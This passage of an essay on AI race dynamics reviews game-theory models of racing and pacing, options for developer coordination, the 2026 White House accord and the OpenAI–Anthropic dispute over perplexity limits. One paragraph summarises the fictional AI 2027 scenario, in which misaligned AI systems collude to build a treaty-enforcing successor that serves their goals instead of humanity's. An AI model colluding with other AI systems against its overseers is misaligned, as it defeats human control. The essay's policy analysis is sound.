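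The firms in that model start level, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows one to be ahead. Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. There is no risk until the leading firm's capability passes the level safety research has reached, and the risk can grow as that gap widens. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

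If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows to that pace while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − g)α. These amounts are the cutoffs for which behaviour can last. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective risk of disaster from racing | Lasting behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
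| Between 0.5 and 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not unconditional racing |

The middle row resembles a stag hunt, since both firms prefer pacing but each would race against a rival that always raced.

When one firm is ahead, the pacing equilibrium requires the leader to use up its lead. The follower races to catch up while the leader pauses or moves no faster than safety research, and then they proceed together. In one example from the middle row, a leader that slows down and then discovers that its rival will never stop racing gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced throughout. The loss is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make the leader race if it expects no restraint in return.

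A longer lead also gives the leader more to lose by waiting, because its profits fall as the follower catches up. If safety research is too far behind, the leader never waits. This is almost the reverse of Armstrong and colleagues' result, in which a longer lead always allows at least as much care. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' leader can be careful and still win, while Fudenberg and Koh's has to let its rival catch up.

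Secrecy makes pacing harder. If rivals see a firm's new capability only after a delay, the firm can race unseen and build a lead that they cannot undo. In the middle row, when the risk also has a low enough ceiling, pacing survives only if the delay is below some limit. With the numbers above, a constant risk and a discount rate of 3, the limit is 0.09 units of time when the risk is 0.6, 0.35 when it is 0.8 and 0.61 when it is 0.9. These units do not correspond to any particular number of months, but the limit is about seven times as long at a risk of 0.9 as at 0.6. Secrecy therefore threatens pacing most when the risk is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

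Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information is consistent with this, because it concerns teams that learn how strong they are before making a single decision. Fudenberg and Koh's firms instead learn whether a rival is keeping its side of an arrangement. In principle, a developer could let an outside evaluator confirm that it is not racing, without anyone publishing an exact ranking. Such confirmation is more valuable when developers keep their best models private for months.

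### More rivals and one-sided restraint

A leading developer with many competitors may be able to devote few resources to safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

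UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, reports Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each can then do more safety work as well as move faster, but they make it more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical number.

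In this model, a firm that credibly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much such a commitment might achieve. In Gan's model, three identical labs each choose a fixed share of computing power to devote to capabilities research. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

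Gan assumes that takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on this research, and sets the prize's sensitivity to speed so that they would choose that share. The table shows what happens when the conditions change.

| Case | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
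|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs race, prize half as sensitive to speed | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs race, prize twice as sensitive to speed | 15 months | 81% |
| All three follow the best common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The rows where the prize's sensitivity changes support Emery and colleagues' claim about decisive races. But the other rows depend on the first, which is an assumption. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the common rule reduces it to about 4%, so coordination removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69.

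If one lab alone adopts the common rule's very slow pace, its two rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if all three labs followed it. For small changes around equal speeds, rivals instead speed up if the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps.

Gan does not study labs that start at different points, but the payoff formula suggests that a lead would do little to change a lab's incentive to speed up. When three labs are level, finishing a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by about 2.5% by improving its odds of winning the prize. For a lab already a year ahead of two level rivals, the gain is still about 2.1%, and for each rival it is about 2.3%. The leader still has much to gain from going faster because its chance of the prize is only 55%,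 compared with a third when all three labs are level.

### How the follower reacts

A lead could also make a follower more reckless. Fernández Domingos and Han tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which analyses 338 participants from 172 pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each game lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

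Choosing Unsafe raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose Safe more often when this maximum was higher, and that players' general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about equally often when the maximum was 60% and when it was 90%.

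In a later, exploratory analysis, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048). In a version that left out first-round choices, the reduction was 21% and was not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

The pattern also depended on what the player had just done. If the player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the same estimates imply that each step of lead raised the odds of choosing Unsafe again by roughly 20%, so the title overstates the finding. The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 80% to 90% higher if the rival had just chosen it. Since people tended to copy their rivals, a leader's visible care or haste might spread. But the setback hit only the player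 who had taken the risk, so the experiment is weak evidence about a catastrophe that both sides would share.

Theory does not settle how a follower will react. Emery and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap raises the risk of disaster when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI product early or test it first. A strong advantage from being first can push both to release too early, sometimes only because each expects the other to. But when the two products are likely to share the same flaws, a firm may prefer to let its rival go first and learn from what happens.

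The argument that a clear lead makes a race safer therefore depends on three conditions. The leader must be able to slow down without losing what it values about being ahead, the follower must not be so hostile that it gambles, and the leader's system must be the main source of danger. If a careless follower could cause a catastrophe by itself, the leader's care would not be enough to prevent one.

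Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) applies the argument to the United States and China. A larger American lead reduces the incentive to race, so faster American progress now could let the United States slow down later, when AI is most dangerous. Merging the Western projects might enlarge the lead by pooling their computing power.

Forethought then gives several reasons this might fail. China might merge its own projects and speed up, or try harder to steal the American models. A single large project might be slowed by bureaucracy and produce fewer new ideas. China might also try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan. And a government that had created the project to beat China might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead. Forethought tentatively guesses that a merger would probably intensify racing with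 China.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the attempt to gain a lead would then have raised both the lead (Δ) and enmity (e). If the lead grew from 0.2 to 0.3 but enmity rose from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.3.

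## What developers could agree on

Torges writes that developers can keep their systems from clashing by building compatible systems or by building one joint system. In 2026 the leading American companies publicly discussed a different kind of agreement, which would set common limits on how fast or how far they develop AI. Limits could give developers more time to deal with the coordination problem, but systems developed within those limits can still clash.

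| | Compatible systems | Joint system | Common limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it prevents** | Costly clashes between separate systems | Clashes and racing among the members | Development that outruns safety work |
| **What makes it hard to negotiate** | Technical details, and whose rule to use | Control, ownership and merging two organisations | The measure, the level and who checks |
| **Does it enforce itself?** | Mostly, if neither side gains by secretly changing its rule | No, but members would find it hard to leave | No, because each side may gain by exceeding the limit |

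### Compatible systems

Developers probably can't agree directly on which bargains their systems will accept, because current training methods leave such rules implicit in what a system has learned. Torges suggests they agree instead on things they control, such as training rewards and environments. One of his examples is a shared social welfare function, a formula that combines every side's interests into a single total for the systems to maximise. It would come with policies for recognising and punishing a system that departs from it.

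Developers could also agree on instructions for the people who approve or reject a system's behaviour during training, or on written guidelines for their systems in high-stakes bargaining. The guidelines would be the easiest to draft, but systems might interpret them differently. In the CT-Bench experiments, contracts in ordinary language sometimes led to worse results than no contract.

A more ambitious example is collaborative game specification, a shared procedure for high-stakes negotiations. Each system reports how it sees the situation, the procedure merges the reports into one description, and a rule chosen beforehand determines the outcome.

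Suppose two systems dispute a resource worth 100. System 1 thinks war would be worth 40 to itself and 20 to system 2, while system 2 thinks war would be worth 30 to each. Both think a fair deal gives each side its value from war plus half of what peace saves. Using their own estimates, system 1 demands 60 and system 2 demands 50, which together is 10 more than the resource is worth. If they average their estimates first, war is worth 35 to system 1 and 25 to system 2, and the same rule gives them 55 and 45.

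The procedure depends on honest reports. If system 1 claims that war would be worth 50 to it instead of 40, its share rises from 55 to 57.5. Developers would therefore also need a way to check these reports. Fearon identified the same problem of private information between states.

A partial agreement can still help. Suppose the developers agree to average the estimates but don't agree on how to divide the resource, and system 2 insists on an equal split. The demands are then 55 and 50, so the gap is 5 instead of 10. Torges notes that compatible systems may allow this kind of partial coordination, whereas developers either build a joint system or don't.

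Torges expects enforcement to cost very little, but the cost depends on the terms, as the earlier example of an agreement to accept 40% showed. He also concedes that a company might back out when it has to pay for the changes, or when new leaders value the agreement less.

### A joint system

Developers could build a joint system through anything from a shared engineering project to a full merger. This prevents clashes completely only if every relevant developer takes part. If only two of three developers build a system together, two systems remain, and they may still fail to reach a bargain.

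Torges tends to favour a joint system, especially in a close race, where neither developer can see the other's design in time to match it. A joint system removes the need to match. It would also end the race between its members, and he thinks it would be much harder to back out of. The members would still have to agree on what the system does when their aims conflict and on how much of it each of them owns. Ownership might be easier to settle, since they can divide shares in any proportion, while there may be no halfway point between two bargaining rules.

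The main argument against expecting a joint system is its transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, negotiating a deal, and running and enforcing it. Torges thinks finding partners would be easy either way, because the few leading developers know each other. He is unsure which agreement would be harder to negotiate. Running a joint system would take far more effort than running a shared standard, because two separate teams would need common management. That effort also grows faster with the number of developers, whereas one more company can easily adopt an existing standard.

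He tentatively concludes that transaction costs favour compatible systems. But these costs might not matter much to a few companies that understood how much was at stake, and he would be surprised if such companies based their decision on them. He is more pessimistic about national projects, which may be reluctant to join forces.

Torges knows of no real case in which organisations merged, or built one system in place of several, to solve a coordination problem. Organisations have built things together for other reasons. European countries founded the physics laboratory CERN because none of them could afford such facilities alone. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain joined the American atomic bomb project because it could not quickly build a bomb alone, and the Americans seem to have expected useful help. The partners were also trying to beat a common enemy, so their agreement is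 a poor model for ending a race. The partnership broke down after Congress restricted the sharing of atomic information in 1946, and Britain went on to build its own bomb.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Such a promise would suit a close race. The charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. Torges thinks there is good reason to believe that OpenAI added this "assist clause" to prevent a dangerous race rather than to help itself succeed.

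In terms of the 3, 2 game, the clause settles in advance who gives way. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough, and when several developers are as close as they were in late 2026, it might be unclear which one to assist. It is also unclear whether the promise still guides OpenAI. The company published a newer statement of its aims, Altman's *Our principles* (2026), in April, and that autumn it proposed shared standards and limits rather than joining a rival.

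AI systems might build a joint system themselves. Like any joint system, it would be only as good as its builders' ability to align it. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in 2025, American and Chinese AI systems design a successor whose official purpose is to enforce a treaty between the two countries. In the darker of the scenario's two endings, both systems are misaligned, and the successor serves their goals instead of those of the people who signed the treaty. The scenario is fiction and isn't evidence of how likely this is, but it shows how two AI systems could solve their bargaining problem at humanity's expense.

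Antitrust law could hinder any agreement between companies. Torges points out that it applies to self-regulation as well as to mergers, but doesn't settle how much the law would allow. A merger of two leading developers would probably face the closest scrutiny. An agreement to make systems compatible should be easier to defend, because competitors often set technical standards together. A private agreement to slow down could look like an agreement to restrict supply, but a law requiring the slowdown would mostly avoid this problem.

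### The White House accord

The first test of common limits in 2026 was an agreement with no limit in it. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models are to set up four layers of control:

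- internal monitoring of what the models can do and whether they are aligned
- an internal team that checks the monitoring
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board

The accord creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

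Gan points out that it contains no penalties and does not address how fast labs develop AI. In Gan's model of three racing labs, each lab therefore gains as much as before from speeding up, so the race doesn't slow. Audits can still reduce risk by encouraging safety work, but the effect is limited. If every lab put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of the assumed 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Coordinating on pace reduces the risk far more in the model.

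The companies' promise to meet regularly and set standards may matter more than the audits. Torges recommends such forums because they structure negotiations and let the parties trade a concession on one issue for one on another. Altman has already tried to use the accord this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that discussing OpenAI's proposed measure could further the accord's goals.

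### The dispute over perplexity

That measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining; lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next fragment of text a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms,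 they correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued more broadly for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

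Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, so a company that could not improve its pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path".

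The figures support the first part of this objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same comparison using o3, which scored 149, in place of o1. So a developer could gain 22 points without getting any closer to a limit on loss. For comparison, the record score of November 2026 on Epoch AI's version of the index was only five points higher than October's best.

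Kaplan also notes that each company measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI and 0.8 at Anthropic may not mean the same thing. This problem looks easier to fix. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily make one test for everybody. They add that Pachocki had already named the difficulty of comparison and the neglect of later training as weaknesses of the proposal.

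OpenAI and Anthropic disagree over what to measure. OpenAI prefers perplexity. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has said it prefers testing what models can do, but has not named a specific measure. Their disagreement resembles the coordination game Bach or Stravinsky if each would rather accept the other's measure than have no common limit.

But the companies' situation differs from the simple game in two ways. They could compromise by using both measures, which the game does not allow but Pachocki's wording already permits. They may also disagree partly about facts, such as whether reinforcement learning is more dangerous than pretraining, and evidence could settle that disagreement without either side compromising.

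According to The Rupture Brief, neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, while Kaplan's post proposes evaluators who work inside the companies. Another possible trade is for OpenAI to accept Anthropic's proposal for evaluators in return for a limit that includes perplexity. Torges hopes forums will make this kind of exchange across issues easier.

### The temptation to exceed a limit

Developers could choose a measure by coin toss, because the loser would still prefer a common measure to none. But agreeing on a measure would not make them comply with the limit, because a company may gain by crossing it while its rival stays below it.

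In the safety race described earlier, compliance depends on detection. A developer that cheats gains 1 now but loses 1 in every later round, because its rival notices and both rush from then on. If the rival notices only with probability q, compliance lasts only if q is at least (1 − d)/d, where d is the discount factor.

| Discount factor | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
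| 0.6 | 67% |
| Below 0.5 | No chance is high enough |

Developers who think the race may soon end will value later rounds less, so checks that are good enough early in a takeoff could be too weak near its end.

Violations of a perplexity limit might be hard to detect. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any text containing that letter. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but subtler versions probably exist. It may also be unclear what counts as cheating in some cases, such as when a company changes what it trains its models to predict.

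The temptation to break a limit also grows with time. While the limit holds, researchers can keep finding better training methods that they are not yet allowed to use at full scale. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. If researchers find a month's worth of improvements every month, a company that breaks the limit after six months could quickly gain about six months of progress. In Bach or Stravinsky, by contrast, waiting does not make it more attractive to leave a match. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, but they would favour it much more if it also restricted research on pretraining methods.

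In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes dealing with the temptation through legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed the new rules.

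Anthropic's voluntary steps suggest why Amodei thinks a law is necessary. In *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on Reuters, Parekh (2026) contrasts the company's 14-day wait before using new models for AI research with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for everyone. A company in a race would probably accept a longer wait if its rivals had to wait too. But Anthropic calls its rule an experiment, and it may just want to try a short wait first.

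Anthropic can keep improving its models in other ways while it delays pretraining, and Kaplan finds the same weakness in OpenAI's proposal. Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, though one morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence about what restraint costs.

### Whether the proposals follow from positions in the race

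A cynic would expect the leading developer to favour limits that preserve the current ranking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for slower progress in September, and argues that the industry shouldn't be left to regulate itself. Amodei writes that his strategy of setting an example for other companies works better when his company is ahead. This reason for wanting the lead is hard to tell apart from an ordinary commercial motive.

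However, a developer's position in the race does not explain every response. Karpf notes that Altman and Musk also reacted favourably, although a cynic would expect their companies to resist a slowdown that left Anthropic ahead. Their support may not mean much, since it is easy to praise a general idea without committing to a particular limit.

OpenAI's choice of perplexity is just as hard to interpret. Its reasoning models improved a great deal at a constant loss, so a limit on loss might not restrict one of its strengths. But Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's figures show almost no progress in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and then a huge improvement in GPT-6.2. If he is right, OpenAI proposed to limit something it had just become much better at.

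The natural way to judge the companies' motives is to ask which of them would reach the limit first, but nobody outside the companies can tell while each measures its loss on different code. A common test would therefore be useful for judging motives as well as for setting a limit.

The companies have sometimes gone beyond praise and taken steps that could hurt them competitively. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood. Altman and Brockman wrote that pausing training and evaluation of their top models in September came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, though Mowshowitz thinks its record is mixed. It would be stronger evidence if a company accepted a limit it expected to reach first, or kept asking for the same limit after its position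 in the race had changed. In early December, the proposals were only weeks old, too recent to show whether a company would keep asking after its position changed.

### Agreements without China

All six signatories of the accord are American companies. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared international standards, with common measurements and incident reporting, and argued that the United States should lead. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported Trump's refusal in early October, shortly after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping. But the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

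This refusal matters most for common limits. An American company that slows down can point to Chinese developers as a reason to speed up again, even if every American rival complies. Amodei answers, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. He wants to keep export controls while seeking coordination on safety. A joint system looks even less likely, because it would require the two countries to share control of their most valuable technology.

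Compatible systems need the least cooperation, because a Chinese developer could match a visible and lasting American design without any treaty, though export controls might make it less willing to. The hotline for reporting incidents could also help if two systems did clash. Torges compares a shared procedure for high-stakes negotiations to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis. But an incident hotline lets each side explain what its system has done without providing a rule for settling what either system should get.
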